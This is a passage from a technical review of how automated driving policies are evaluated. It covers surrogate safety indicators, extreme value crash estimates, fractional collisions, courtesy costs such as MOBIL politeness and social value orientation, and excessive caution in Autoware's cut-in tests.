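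Where the braking happens also matters. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Hunter and colleagues compared hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight intersections with traffic lights. They found a strong correlation specifically for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line. Braking closer to the line may often be just a late stop for a red light.

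All of this evidence compares places. Much the same drivers pass through a bad merge and a good one, so the difference in crashes comes mostly from the road. A test of driving policies compares drivers on the same road, and a correlation between places may not hold between drivers. Antonsson (2024), in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*, objects that hard braking can be a sign of skill, as when a driver stops for a child who runs out between parked cars, and that a careless driver can roll smoothly into a collision. Both examples are good, but the paper's claim that acceleration data has no correlation with risk goes too far, given Google's results, and Antonsson's company has applied for patents on a competing measure. An accelerometer in the ego vehicle also does not record the braking that the vehicle forces on the car behind.

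### Does the warning come in time?

Another way to check an indicator is to see whether it warns of each crash while the crash can still be avoided. In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculated, for each moment of recorded trips, whether any combination of braking and steering could still have avoided a collision, given what other road users actually did next. Once no such combination exists, a warning is too late.

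One study compared three indicators on 5,050 simulated motorway trips of 400 metres, 50 of which ended in a crash. Time-to-collision, which the study computed only for the vehicle ahead, did worst overall. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric, which measures how hard the vehicle would have to manoeuvre if everyone else kept their speed and heading, gave fewer false alarms for the crashes it caught. MPrISM, which assumes the other driver does the worst thing possible, caught the most crashes but gave more false alarms.

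Lane changes caused problems for all three indicators, time-to-collision, the PEGASUS metric and MPrISM. In one crash, another car cut in sharply, and neither time-to-collision nor the PEGASUS metric gave a warning in time. In another, two cars moved into the same lane at once, and all three indicators missed it. Yan and colleagues also tested the indicators on a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. MPrISM gave 0.7 seconds' warning and the PEGASUS metric gave 0.5, while time-to-collision gave none because the other car was entering from the side.

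The test counts any alarm on a trip without a crash as false, because Yan and colleagues saw no objective way to define a near miss. An indicator therefore scores better if it raises no alarm when the ego vehicle cuts in and the follower only just stops. The results apply to crash warnings and do not settle whether a near-miss count is a fair measure of someone's driving.

The choice of indicator also depends on the kind of conflict. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no single indicator is valid everywhere. Validating one indicator at junctions provides little evidence that another is valid on motorways.

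### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory estimates how often crashes should happen without using any crash records. Engineers have long used the same mathematics to estimate rare floods from ordinary high water. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, used a version called peaks over threshold. In general it works as follows:

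1. Take the minimum time-to-collision of each conflict and put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher values are worse and a crash is 0.
2. Choose a threshold *u*, say −1.5 seconds, and keep only the conflicts above it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tails of other distributions, to the amounts by which they exceed *u*.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance that one of these conflicts reaches 0.
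5. Multiply that chance by the number of such conflicts in the period of interest.

The chance in step 4 is

$$R = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{0-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale *σ* describes how spread out the values are, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly the tail thins out. If *ξ* is negative, there is a worst possible value, and if that value is below 0, the estimated probability of a crash is zero.

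For example, suppose a policy has 200 conflicts with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds in 10,000 km, and the best fit has *ξ* = −0.20 and *σ* = 0.40. Then *R* is (1 − 0.75)⁵, or about 0.001, and the policy would be expected to crash about 0.2 times in that distance. But with 200 conflicts the standard error of *ξ* is nearly 0.06, so other fits are plausible. In the table, *σ* changes along with *ξ*, as it would in a real fit.

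| Shape *ξ* | Scale *σ* | Median time-to-collision | Expected crashes in 10,000 km | One crash every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.350 | 1.27 s | 0.74 | 13,500 km |
| −0.20 | 0.400 | 1.24 s | 0.20 | 51,000 km |
| −0.25 | 0.425 | 1.23 s | 0.04 | 261,000 km |
| −0.30 | 0.450 | 1.22 s | 0 | Never |

The typical conflict is almost the same in every row, but the estimated crash rate ranges from one every 13,500 km to zero. Recording more conflicts would narrow this range. The method assumes the conflicts are independent and driving conditions stay the same. Like a collision rate, the result does not measure crash severity.

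Liu and colleagues tested the method on five junctions in Leeds. They simulated an hour of morning traffic five times at each junction with a model that had learned from recorded driving, did the same with a rule-based model, and compared the predictions with three years of police records. With learned traffic, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals around the real crash rates when they fitted each run separately, and three of five did when they pooled the runs. With rule-based traffic, every prediction was either zero or statistically invalid. The Intelligent Driver Model did no better. Liu and colleagues suspect that the default settings caused the poor results, since earlier researchers got usable predictions after calibrating a rule-based model to the junctions they studied.

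The success with learned traffic is weaker evidence than it seems. The five junctions had only 17 crashes between them, so the intervals are wide. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals, with an average error of 0.65 compared with 0.61 for the method. The method did correctly identify the junction with the most crashes.

The published formula is also flawed because it multiplies *R* by the number of observation periods in a year without including the number of conflicts (step 5 above). For one junction, this formula gives about 0.02 crashes a year with the pooled parameters. The published prediction is 0.04, close enough, given rounding, to suggest that the researchers also left the number of conflicts out of their calculation. Including it could raise the predictions many times over. The formula also treats every hour of the year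 as a weekday rush hour, which raises the estimate.

Counting simulated crashes directly was much worse. At one junction the learned traffic crashed 27 times in five hours, or 47,304 times a year, while police recorded fewer than three crashes a year there. Recorded driving contains very few crashes for a model to learn from, but near misses are fairly common. In learned traffic, near misses may therefore be better evidence than the collision rate.

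The most basic assumption is that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. Jiao and colleagues, whose risk score also draws on extreme value theory, explicitly make a similar assumption by treating potential collisions as continuations of previously safe interactions. This assumption fits a driver who brakes slightly too late better than one who never looks up. In the 100-car study, 9 of the 14 drivers who crashed in a conflict with a vehicle ahead did not react at all. Jonasson and Rootzén applied extreme value statistics to the same study and found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and crashes in which the car struck the one in front. They concluded that the study's crashes of this type had little relevance for improving safety. One could equally conclude that the near-crashes had little to do with the crashes. Either way, it is hard to justify extrapolating from one to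 the other for this type of event.

### When the driver is a computer

These ratios all come from human drivers, and a computer may get a different number of crashes out of the same conflicts. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 18.75 m to stop. A computer that reacts in 0.1 seconds can wait until the queue is 22.5 m away, a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds, and still stop with 2.25 m to spare. A person who takes a second to react from the same point has 7.5 m left and would have to brake at 15 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. If the computer always stopped like this, it would have a great many "near misses" and perhaps very few crashes. (Its passengers might not enjoy it.)

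Near misses can also understate the risk of a crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo point out in *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors* that an automated system may respond late because it failed to recognise an object. The late response looks like a distracted driver's mistake but has a different cause. A system that cannot recognise a certain kind of trailer may have no near misses with such trailers before it hits one.

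*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on how much the share of conflicts that end in a crash depends on the driver. The researchers, who work at the automated driving company Nuro, took 205 real conflicts that another road user had started, rebuilt them in simulation and put Nuro's system in the place of the person who had to respond. The people had crashed in 103 of the conflicts, and the system crashed in 26. Many of the conflicts were included because someone had crashed, which makes the people look worse than average. A fairer comparison is with a model of how a range of human drivers would respond, which gave 68 expected crashes. On that basis, a ratio of crashes to conflicts fitted to people would overstate the system's crashes by a factor of 2.6. This is a company's simulation of its own product, but even a much smaller difference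 would be enough to reverse a close comparison.

Data from human drivers may apply better to conflicts that the ego vehicle starts. When it cuts in, a person behind usually has to resolve the conflict, so the chance of a crash depends largely on human reactions. Kusano and colleagues call the road user who first does something surprising the initiator and the one who has to react the responder. These roles are separate from legal fault. Counting near misses separately by the ego vehicle's role would avoid mixing conflicts that a computer resolves with those that people have to resolve.

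### What if the other driver had been slower?

*Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) points out that a rear-end near-crash easily becomes a crash if the following driver reacts more slowly or brakes less hard. Simulation can estimate this risk. Roy-Singh and colleagues first identify the initiator, the responder and the earliest moment at which the responder could have noticed the problem. They then rerun the conflict with many possible responders, whose reaction times and braking follow distributions from human data. Each run ends in a miss or in a collision with an associated severity. The "fractional collision" is the total probability of the runs that end in a collision.

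In the earlier cut-in, a follower who can brake at 8 m/s² has just under a second to start braking. If 10% of drivers take longer than that, the cut-in counts as 0.1 collisions, even if the follower in the recording stopped easily. The risk is assigned to the initiator, so an ego vehicle that cuts in and is hit from behind would be held responsible, while many benchmark fault rules excuse it. The estimate depends heavily on the slowest reactions, and it doubles if 20% of drivers are that slow.

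Roy-Singh and colleagues tested the method on 82 scenes from SHRP2, 17 of them collisions. It predicted 17.15 collisions, within 1% of the true number, while a model in which nobody reacts predicted 34. The total is accurate because two errors cancel. The method predicted 12.6 collisions in the 17 scenes that ended in one and 4.56 in the 65 that did not. Some of this is intended, since an average driver would have avoided some of the real crashes and crashed in some of the near misses. But it means the total depends on the mix of scenes. The 82 scenes came from a larger set of 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions, in which crashes were a much smaller share. If the sampled scenes were typical of that set, the method would predict about 59 collisions where there were 33. On dashboard-camera clips, most of which showed crashes, it predicted too few, 79 where there were 131.

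The absolute numbers need caution, but the method can still find risky manoeuvres that a collision count would miss. Nuro replayed 250,000 miles of recorded driving with a version of its software in control and found six conflicts with other vehicles that the software had started and that carried some risk of a crash. The expected total from all six was 0.4 collisions that would injure someone and 1.7 that would damage property. In one conflict, the car turned right into a gap in traffic and then stopped for no reason after entering the lane. The model estimated that 91.5% of drivers would have avoided a crash and that the other 8.5% would have had one serious enough to injure someone. Roy-Singh and colleagues accept that replay can inflate such figures, because a recorded car may speed up before the simulated reaction begins, but they would rather review a few false alarms than miss a real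 fault.

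## How can courtesy to other drivers be measured?

Fractional collisions measure the danger that a manoeuvre creates. The score is zero if every plausible follower could brake in time, even if all of them had to slow down sharply and arrived late. Courtesy cost is meant to capture that slowing and delay. Traffic engineers had already written a simple formula for part of this cost to make simulated drivers change lanes.

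### MOBIL and the politeness factor

The formula belongs to a lane-change rule called MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". Treiber and Kesting (2009), in *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL*, express both the benefit of a lane and the risk of moving into it as accelerations. In the version that *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) gives, a driver changes lanes if

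$$\tilde{a}_c - a_c + p\,\big(\tilde{a}_n - a_n + \tilde{a}_o - a_o\big) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The subscript *c* stands for the car that might change lanes, *n* for its new follower and *o* for its old one. Each *a* is a car's acceleration if *c* stays in its lane, and each *ã* is the car's acceleration if *c* changes lanes. The politeness factor *p* sets how much the followers' gains and losses count. The threshold Δ*a*<sub>th</sub>, typically 0.2 m/s², prevents lane changes for trivial gains. A separate safety rule, also given in *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022), forbids any change that would make the new follower brake harder than a fixed limit, often 4 m/s².

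Suppose a lane change would let the ego vehicle accelerate by an extra 0.8 m/s². The new follower, now at a steady speed, would have to brake at 2.25 m/s², as in the earlier cut-in, and there is no vehicle behind in the old lane. At a politeness of 0, the left side is 0.8 and the ego vehicle changes lanes. At 0.5, the left side is 0.8 − 1.125, or −0.325, and it stays in its lane. The safety limit allows the change in both cases, so only the politeness term can keep the follower from having to brake. With the usual threshold, the change goes ahead at any politeness below about 0.27.

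*Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) describes positive politeness as altruism, zero as egoism and negative values as aggressiveness. A driver with negative politeness counts other drivers' braking as a benefit. *StylePredict* (2020) gives its conservative simulated drivers a politeness of 0.5 and a safety limit of 3 m/s². Its aggressive drivers have a politeness of 0 and a limit of 9 m/s², so they may cut in even when this forces the follower to make an emergency stop.

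MOBIL also lets one driver's gain offset another's loss. If the ego vehicle's departure allowed its old follower to accelerate by an extra 1.5 m/s², the total at a politeness of 0.5 would rise to 0.425 and the change would go ahead, even though the new follower would still brake just as hard. The rule uses only the accelerations at the moment of the change, so a follower stuck behind a slow car for the next minute counts the same as one that is soon free again.

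### Worse off than in which world?

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, extended the comparison from a single moment to a whole planned trajectory. They were worried that cars would become more aggressive as they got better at predicting people. A planner that only avoids other cars' predicted paths tends to be timid, while one that knows a driver will brake for it can cut in and rely on that. Their remedy was to add a courtesy term to the ego vehicle's own cost:

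$$C_{\text{court}} = \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

Here *C<sub>H</sub>* is the human driver's cost under the ego vehicle's plan. It includes penalties for losing speed, discomfort, getting too close to other cars and being far from the goal. *C<sub>H</sub>*<sup>alt</sup> is the lowest cost the same driver could have had in an alternative world. The planner multiplies the difference by a weight and adds it to the ego vehicle's cost. Without the subtraction, the ego vehicle would also be penalized for costs it did not cause, such as those from an existing traffic jam, and might become too cautious. Because the term cannot fall below zero, the ego vehicle is not rewarded for leaving the human driver better off than in the alternative.

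Sun and colleagues considered three alternative worlds: one without the ego vehicle, one in which it does everything it can to help the human driver, and one in which it continues as before. In many situations the choice among them makes no difference. For example, when the ego vehicle has to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver, that driver crosses the junction at a steady speed in all three. A selfish ego vehicle turns at once and makes the driver brake, while a courteous one waits in the middle of the junction until the driver has passed.

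The choice matters when the human driver is turning right and the ego vehicle is approaching from the left and going straight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inconvenience to the human is 1 for turning at once and 4 for having to wait.

| Alternative world | Human's cost there | Courtesy cost if the ego vehicle goes first | Courtesy cost if it yields | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
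| The ego vehicle is absent | 1 | 3 | 0 | The human |
| The ego vehicle helps | 1 | 3 | 0 | The human |
| The ego vehicle keeps its speed | 4 | 0 | 0 | The ego vehicle |

In the last row, yielding would slow the ego vehicle without lowering its courtesy cost, so it drives on. The simulations by Sun and colleagues produced the same order in each case. Choosing the alternative world therefore means deciding who has priority. If the human is leaving a side road with a yield sign, the last row fits the traffic rules and the first two are too generous to the human.

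The last alternative can also understate discourtesy, because the planner updates it at every step. Once the ego vehicle is halfway through a cut-in, "what it was doing before" is the cut-in. Similarly, a car that speeds towards a junction makes the alternative worse for everyone else, which lowers the courtesy cost of continuing. Anyone using this alternative to score a policy should fix it before the manoeuvre begins.

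In simulated lane changes, a higher weight on courtesy made the autonomous car leave a larger gap, until the human driver no longer had to brake. When the human was driving slightly faster, the autonomous car merged behind instead. These were small demonstrations on a one-tenth-scale road, using a planner with a one-second horizon and access to the human's cost function.

Sun and colleagues also tested the idea on recordings of human drivers. They took 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California and used 100 of them to estimate what the drivers were trying to achieve, with and without a courtesy term. On the other 53, the model with the courtesy term produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the car behind. An extra term nearly always improves the fit to training data, but this one also helped on new lane changes, which suggests that people do take the driver behind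 into account. Sun and colleagues warn against copying the weight on courtesy from people, since society may want automated cars to be more courteous than people are.

### Caps on other people's acceleration

*Trajectory Planning for Automated Driving in Intersection Scenarios using Driver Models* (Speidel, Phan-Huu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the human driver's overall cost with a change in acceleration, which is easier to calculate. The planner predicts the acceleration of each car that the ego vehicle might merge in front of, with and without a reaction to the ego vehicle. The courtesy cost is essentially the average absolute difference between the two predictions over about ten seconds. If it exceeds 0.9 m/s², the planner rejects the manoeuvre outright. For crossing paths, the planner instead requires at least one second between the ego vehicle leaving the shared area and the other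 car arriving.

Averaging hides hard braking. In the cut-in, the follower has to lose 6 m/s. If it then stays at the lower speed, the average change over ten seconds is 0.6 m/s², whether it brakes gently at 2.25 m/s² for 2.7 seconds or at 9 m/s² for 0.7 seconds. Both are within the cap, although the second is emergency braking.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, went further and predicted a probability for every action the other driver might take, with and without the ego vehicle. Their courtesy reward is

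$$R_{\text{courtesy}} = e^{-D_{\text{KL}}\left[P_{\text{without}}\,\|\,P_{\text{with}}\right]}$$

*D*<sub>KL</sub> is the same measure of difference that Cornelisse and colleagues used to keep their policy close to human driving. The reward is 1 if the ego vehicle has no effect on the other driver's likely behaviour, and it approaches 0 as the effect grows. Any change lowers the reward, so letting someone drive faster than planned can reduce it as much as making them brake.

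Courtesy in this sense can involve speeding up as well as slowing down. In simulated roundabouts, a courteous car that was already ahead sped up to leave more room behind it. On average, courteous cars kept 10.3 m from the other car and resolved the encounter in 4.4 seconds, compared with 8.7 m and 4.6 seconds for egoistic ones. The other car always had exact information about what the ego vehicle would do, so real encounters might take longer.

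### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving. A driver with orientation *φ* tries to maximise

$$g = r_{\text{self}}\cos\varphi + r_{\text{other}}\sin\varphi$$

At 0° the driver is egoistic, and only the driver's own reward counts. At 45° the driver's reward and the other person's count equally, which Schwarting and colleagues call prosocial. At 90° the driver is altruistic and cares only about the other person's reward. At −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other person's loss.

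For angles between −90° and 90°, dividing the formula by cos *φ* gives the driver's own reward plus tan *φ* times the other's. If the rewards are accelerations, tan *φ* is MOBIL's politeness factor. A politeness of 0.5 corresponds to about 27°, and a prosocial driver has a politeness of 1. With no threshold, the example lane change is worthwhile for any driver whose angle is below about 20°.

Schwarting and colleagues estimated the angle from drivers' movements in 92 recorded motorway merges and used it to predict what each driver would do next. Compared with a model that treats each driver separately, a model of interacting egoistic drivers had 5% less error, and one that kept updating each driver's angle had 25% less. The researchers also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others.

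The angle is harder to use for scoring a policy because it describes a motive, not an effect. A prosocial car can still force another driver to make an emergency stop if it misjudges a gap, and an egoistic car inconveniences nobody on an empty road. The same movement can also have several motives. *SocialTraj* (2025) gives an example in which a car at 16 m/s starts to move into a lane where its neighbour is doing 7 m/s, then brakes. The paper interprets the braking as a partial shift towards cooperation, but a selfish driver joining slower traffic would have to brake too.

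*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle does not distinguish a selfish driver, who cares about their own safety, from a reckless one, who cares about nobody's. The formula in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) cannot represent a competitive driver, because it calculates the angle in real time from two rewards that are always positive, which keeps the angle between 0° and 90°.

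### Running the scene twice

A planner uses a courtesy term to choose between manoeuvres, and it relies on its own predictions. An evaluator needs to know what a finished manoeuvre did to other people, whatever the policy predicted. In simulation, this takes two runs:

1. Save every road user's position, speed, lane and destination just before the manoeuvre, along with the seed that fixes the simulator's random choices.
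2. Let the policy carry out the manoeuvre and record everyone's movements.
3. Restore the saved scene and run it again with a reference action, such as staying in lane.
4. For each of the other road users, subtract the second run from the first.

For road user *i*, the three most useful differences are

$$\Delta B_i = B_i^{\text{with}} - B_i^{\text{without}}, \qquad \Delta T_i = T_i^{\text{with}} - T_i^{\text{without}}, \qquad \Delta L_i = L_i^{\text{with}} - L_i^{\text{without}}$$

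where *B* is the hardest braking, *T* is the time taken to reach a fixed point further on, and *L* is the number of lane changes. Forced braking is the part of the braking that disappears in the second run. If the follower would have braked just as hard for a red light, Δ*B* is zero.

All three are needed. Suppose the follower in the cut-in was travelling at 12 m/s, and the ego vehicle holds 6 m/s for the next 100 m.

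| Follower's reaction | Extra peak braking | Delay over 100 m | Extra lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once, just hard enough | 2.25 m/s² | 7 s | 0 |
| Waits a second, then brakes just hard enough | 9 m/s² | 7 s | 0 |
| Swerves into the next lane | About 0 | About 0 | 1 |

Measuring only the following driver's delay does not distinguish a gentle slowdown from an emergency stop, because in both cases the follower ends up right behind the ego vehicle at the same speed. Measuring how hard the follower brakes would separate these cases, but on its own it would miss a driver who swerved instead of braking.

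*BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset from the CARLA simulator, shows that paired runs are practical. Each rerun keeps the same route, scenario, random seed and settings, but overrides the driver's action, for example by making the car accelerate straight ahead or brake. The normal driver takes over again after 50 simulator steps. The paper limits its claims to short-term effects, so measuring a delay that builds up over a minute would need longer runs.

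The reference action has to be something a reasonable driver could have done, and some staged tests already provide one. In the overtaking test by Rong and colleagues, the ego vehicle is stuck behind a stopped car while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The test counts the encounter as successfully staged whether the ego vehicle waits or pulls out, as long as the oncoming car passes within 4 m. Comparing the oncoming car's braking in the two cases would measure how discourteous it is to pull out.

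In simulators with random traffic, this method requires many pairs of runs, because other cars may behave differently even when the ego vehicle does not. Comparing runs that both use the reference action shows how much difference arises by chance. The method is useless in log replay, where the extra braking is always zero.

On a real road, only one of the two runs happens. Cameras and sensors can record how hard the follower braked, but the evaluator has to predict what it would have done in the other run. This is fairly easy if the follower was driving at a steady speed on a clear motorway, and difficult if it was approaching a queue. Delay is even harder to estimate because people outside a car usually don't know where it is going, as *SocialDriveGen* points out.

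### When the model of the follower is wrong

Two runs with the same traffic model share many of its errors, and some of these cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. Errors in predicting how people react to the manoeuvre do not cancel, because the reaction occurs in only one run. The models are also weakest at predicting these reactions, because recordings contain few rude merges.

The settings of the Intelligent Driver Model affect courtesy cost as much as counts of hard braking. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) lists settings for normal, timid and aggressive drivers. The cut-in here is milder than before and leaves a gap of 33 m. The follower is again travelling at its desired speed of 12 m/s and the ego vehicle at 6 m/s, so constant braking of 0.55 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision. The last column shows the result of applying MOBIL with a gain of 0.8 m/s², a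 politeness of 0.25 and the usual threshold.

| Assumed follower | Initial braking in the model | MOBIL total | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.4 m/s² | 0.45 | Goes ahead |
| Normal | 2.2 m/s² | 0.25 | Goes ahead |
| Timid | 3.5 m/s² | −0.07 | Does not |

The ego vehicle does the same thing in each row, but its courtesy cost varies by a factor of 2.5. It looks most considerate among aggressive drivers because they accept small gaps and brake the least. All three followers also react instantly, so the results never include late, hard braking. It would be better to assume a distribution of reaction times, like the one used for fractional collisions.

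A policy can also learn to exploit the model of other drivers used to evaluate it. If the evaluator and the planner use the same simulated drivers, the planner's predictions are always correct and the policy seems to leave just enough room. Hu, Lian and colleagues warn in *MPCFormer* (2025) that planners with strong assumptions about other drivers may fail when those drivers behave differently. A fairer test would use a traffic model that the policy has not encountered before.

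People may not react to an automated car as they do to one another. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* that models of human drivers learned in traffic without automated cars may not hold once people encounter such cars. For instance, if drivers discover that a robotaxi always yields, they may stop leaving gaps for it. Recordings of people around real robotaxis would help, but they would need regular updating as people get used to the cars.

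### How much imposition is normal?

Merging into dense traffic always affects another driver. Suppose cars are travelling at 12 m/s with gaps of 18 m, or 1.5 seconds. An ego vehicle 5 m long that merges into the middle of a gap leaves 6.5 m behind it. To restore an 18 m gap, the follower has to drop back by 11.5 m, which delays it by about a second. It can do this by driving 1 m/s slower for 11.5 seconds, with hardly any braking. The merge therefore has to delay the follower but doesn't have to make it brake hard, and a policy that never caused either would never merge in such traffic.

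One sensible way to measure a policy's courtesy is to compare its merges with those of human drivers at the same place in similar traffic. If human drivers typically make the car behind brake at 1 m/s² and the policy makes it brake at 3 m/s², the policy is less courteous. The full distribution of braking rates would be more informative than the average, because a policy might merge gently most of the time but force an emergency stop in one merge out of a hundred.

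Courtesy to one driver can delay others. Speidel and colleagues simulated a T-junction where the ego vehicle had to turn left into traffic. With equal weights on progress and courtesy, it merged between two cars. When they quadrupled the courtesy weight, it slowed down for a long time and let the second car go as well. Suppose such a wait takes six seconds and four cars are queued behind. Their drivers lose a total of 24 seconds, perhaps to save one driver two seconds. A courtesy measure that covers only the driver the ego vehicle would merge in front of gives the long wait a perfect score. Speidel and colleagues counted the vehicles on merging and crossing routes, but their courtesy term leaves out any queue behind the ego vehicle.

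In one example from Sun and colleagues, the ego vehicle had to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. The courtesy term covered the oncoming human driver but not a third car behind the ego vehicle. When the weight on courtesy was high enough, the ego vehicle reversed to block the third car until the human had passed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be practical on a real road. Adding up the effects on all road users would remove the incentive to block the third car, but a sum can also hide one very hard stop among many small gains, as in MOBIL. Reporting the total delay together with the worst forced braking would avoid both problems.

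*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five courtesy strategies across a road network. Courteous cars could also benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. In moderate and heavy traffic, the Egoism strategy gave better mobility and fairness than Altruism at the same level of courtesy, but worse safety. There may be no single best level of courtesy, because it depends on how much delay is worth accepting for a given gain in safety.

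Norms also vary from place to place. Wang and colleagues estimated what drivers entering roundabouts cared about most. Courtesy was the dominant motive 31.0% of the time at an American roundabout with yield signs, compared with 14.4% at a German one with the same signs. They attribute the difference to culture, but they had only 25 pairs of cars from the American roundabout and 26 from the German one, and the two sites may differ in layout and traffic. At another American roundabout, which had stop signs, courtesy was dominant 49% of the time, so the two American sites differed about as much as the two countries did.

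One response is to let the car learn local customs. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, designed a car that copies what the drivers around it consistently do. It moved over for an ambulance without having been given the rule, but it also sped when everyone else did and followed three cars off a motorway at the wrong exit. In a town where everyone cuts in, it would presumably learn to do the same. For evaluation, it seems better to separate the measurement from the norm. Braking in m/s² means the same in Boston and Berlin, and each city can decide how much of it is acceptable.

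### What evaluations in 2025 and 2026 record

Courtesy still appears more often in the design of driving systems than in their test results. *Learn2Drive* (2025) builds social value orientation into a controller's objective, *SocialTraj* uses it to predict other drivers, and *SocialDriveGen* uses a version of it to generate varied traffic. None of these uses requires measuring how much a finished policy burdens others.

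A planner described as socially aware may still have no courtesy term. Hu and colleagues trained theirs to predict how nearby cars will react, but its cost function covers only the ego vehicle's position, speed, comfort and steering. Their main results are a success rate of 94.67%, a 15.75% gain in driving efficiency and a collision rate of 0.5%, down from 21.25% for an earlier planner. These three figures would be the same if other drivers had braked hard to make room for the new planner, though it may well be more considerate than the earlier one.

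Road tests can also miss a car's effect on other drivers. *TreeIRL* (2025) tested a learned planner on public roads but did not use collisions as a measure, because a safety driver always takes over first. It recorded miles between takeovers, episodes of slow driving, and jerky or uncomfortable braking by the test car. A passenger would notice most of these events, but if a driver behind the car had to brake, the data would not show it unless someone on board thought the manoeuvre unsafe and intervened.

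Some newer measures include other cars' braking but do not isolate the ego vehicle's effect on it. *CounterScene* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenes, pools the time steps of all road users and reports the share with hard braking. It has no second run for comparison, so it also counts braking for a red light. Pooling dilutes rare events, too. In a ten-second scene with 20 cars, one driver braking hard for one second raises the rate by only 0.5 percentage points.

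*MIND-CAVs* (2026) counts "unnecessary braking", but only when no other vehicle is within 50 m, which excludes nearly all forced braking. The speed must also fall by more than 5 km/h between two readings about a tenth of a second apart. That is a deceleration of almost 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can produce, so the count as defined should nearly always be zero.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) comes closer to a with-and-without test by editing recorded scenes and checking whether six driving policies respond to a pedestrian. Of 787 cases that called for a response, only 15 (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance. In the paper's results, the policy with the most encounters under 1.5 seconds would also rank first on responsiveness alone. To measure courtesy, researchers would instead have to change the policy's manoeuvre and see how the pedestrian responds, which requires a simulated pedestrian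 who can react.

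## What does a collision rate miss about excessive caution and driver frustration?

Braking early, hesitating and stopping help a policy avoid collisions, but they can also hold up or surprise the people behind. A collision rate reflects the avoided collisions but doesn't measure the delay or surprise.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that very wide safety margins slow traffic, and that a car may get hit from behind if it brakes harder or earlier than other drivers expect. To pass their assessment, a car must avoid a collision in every sampled version of a situation. They then rate its safety margins as aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative or ultra-conservative, and compare its braking with the braking that the situation required, but neither result affects whether the car passes.

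### Autoware's cut-in test

The team's companion paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applies the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the university's test track. In the cut-in test, another car moves into Autoware's lane ahead of it at a constant speed. The researchers chose 36 combinations of gap and speed difference and ran each three times. Autoware had no collisions in the 108 runs, so it passed. Measured by time-to-collision, however, 98 of the runs (91%) counted as ultra-conservative.

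The braking records help explain why. Autoware began to brake within 0.1 seconds in every run, and its average deceleration was always between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², although the deceleration it needed ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². It therefore responded to a nearly harmless cut-in much as it did to a dangerous one. It over-braked most in 17 low-risk runs, where 0.16 to 0.90 m/s² would have been enough and it braked roughly two to twelve times as hard.

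Over-braking here means braking more than necessary, not braking harshly. On the scale in Westhofen's catalogue, 2 m/s² is about the upper limit of an ordinary reaction. A driver behind Autoware would have to slow down unnecessarily but would seldom have to brake hard. The test had no car behind Autoware, so the researchers could not measure this effect.

Autoware was unsafe overall, so it is not an example of a car made safe by timidity. It failed eight of the 14 tests. It hit pedestrians who crossed without a crosswalk in 79% of runs. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, it never steered away, and it collided in 109 of 153 runs. In simulated city traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. Its overall collision rate would have quickly revealed that it was unsafe. The cut-in result supports the narrower point that a collision-free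 record in one kind of situation does not show whether the braking was proportionate.

### How much caution is "ultra-conservative"?

The rating depends on a normalised scale. For each run, the researchers calculate the minimum time-to-collision that a reference braking manoeuvre would have produced if it had begun at once (*T*₀), and if it had begun after a typical human delay of 1.5 seconds (*T*₁.₅). They then place the car's actual minimum, *T*<sub>min</sub>, between the two:

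$$N = \frac{\ln T_0 - \ln T_{\min}}{\ln T_0 - \ln T_{1.5}}$$

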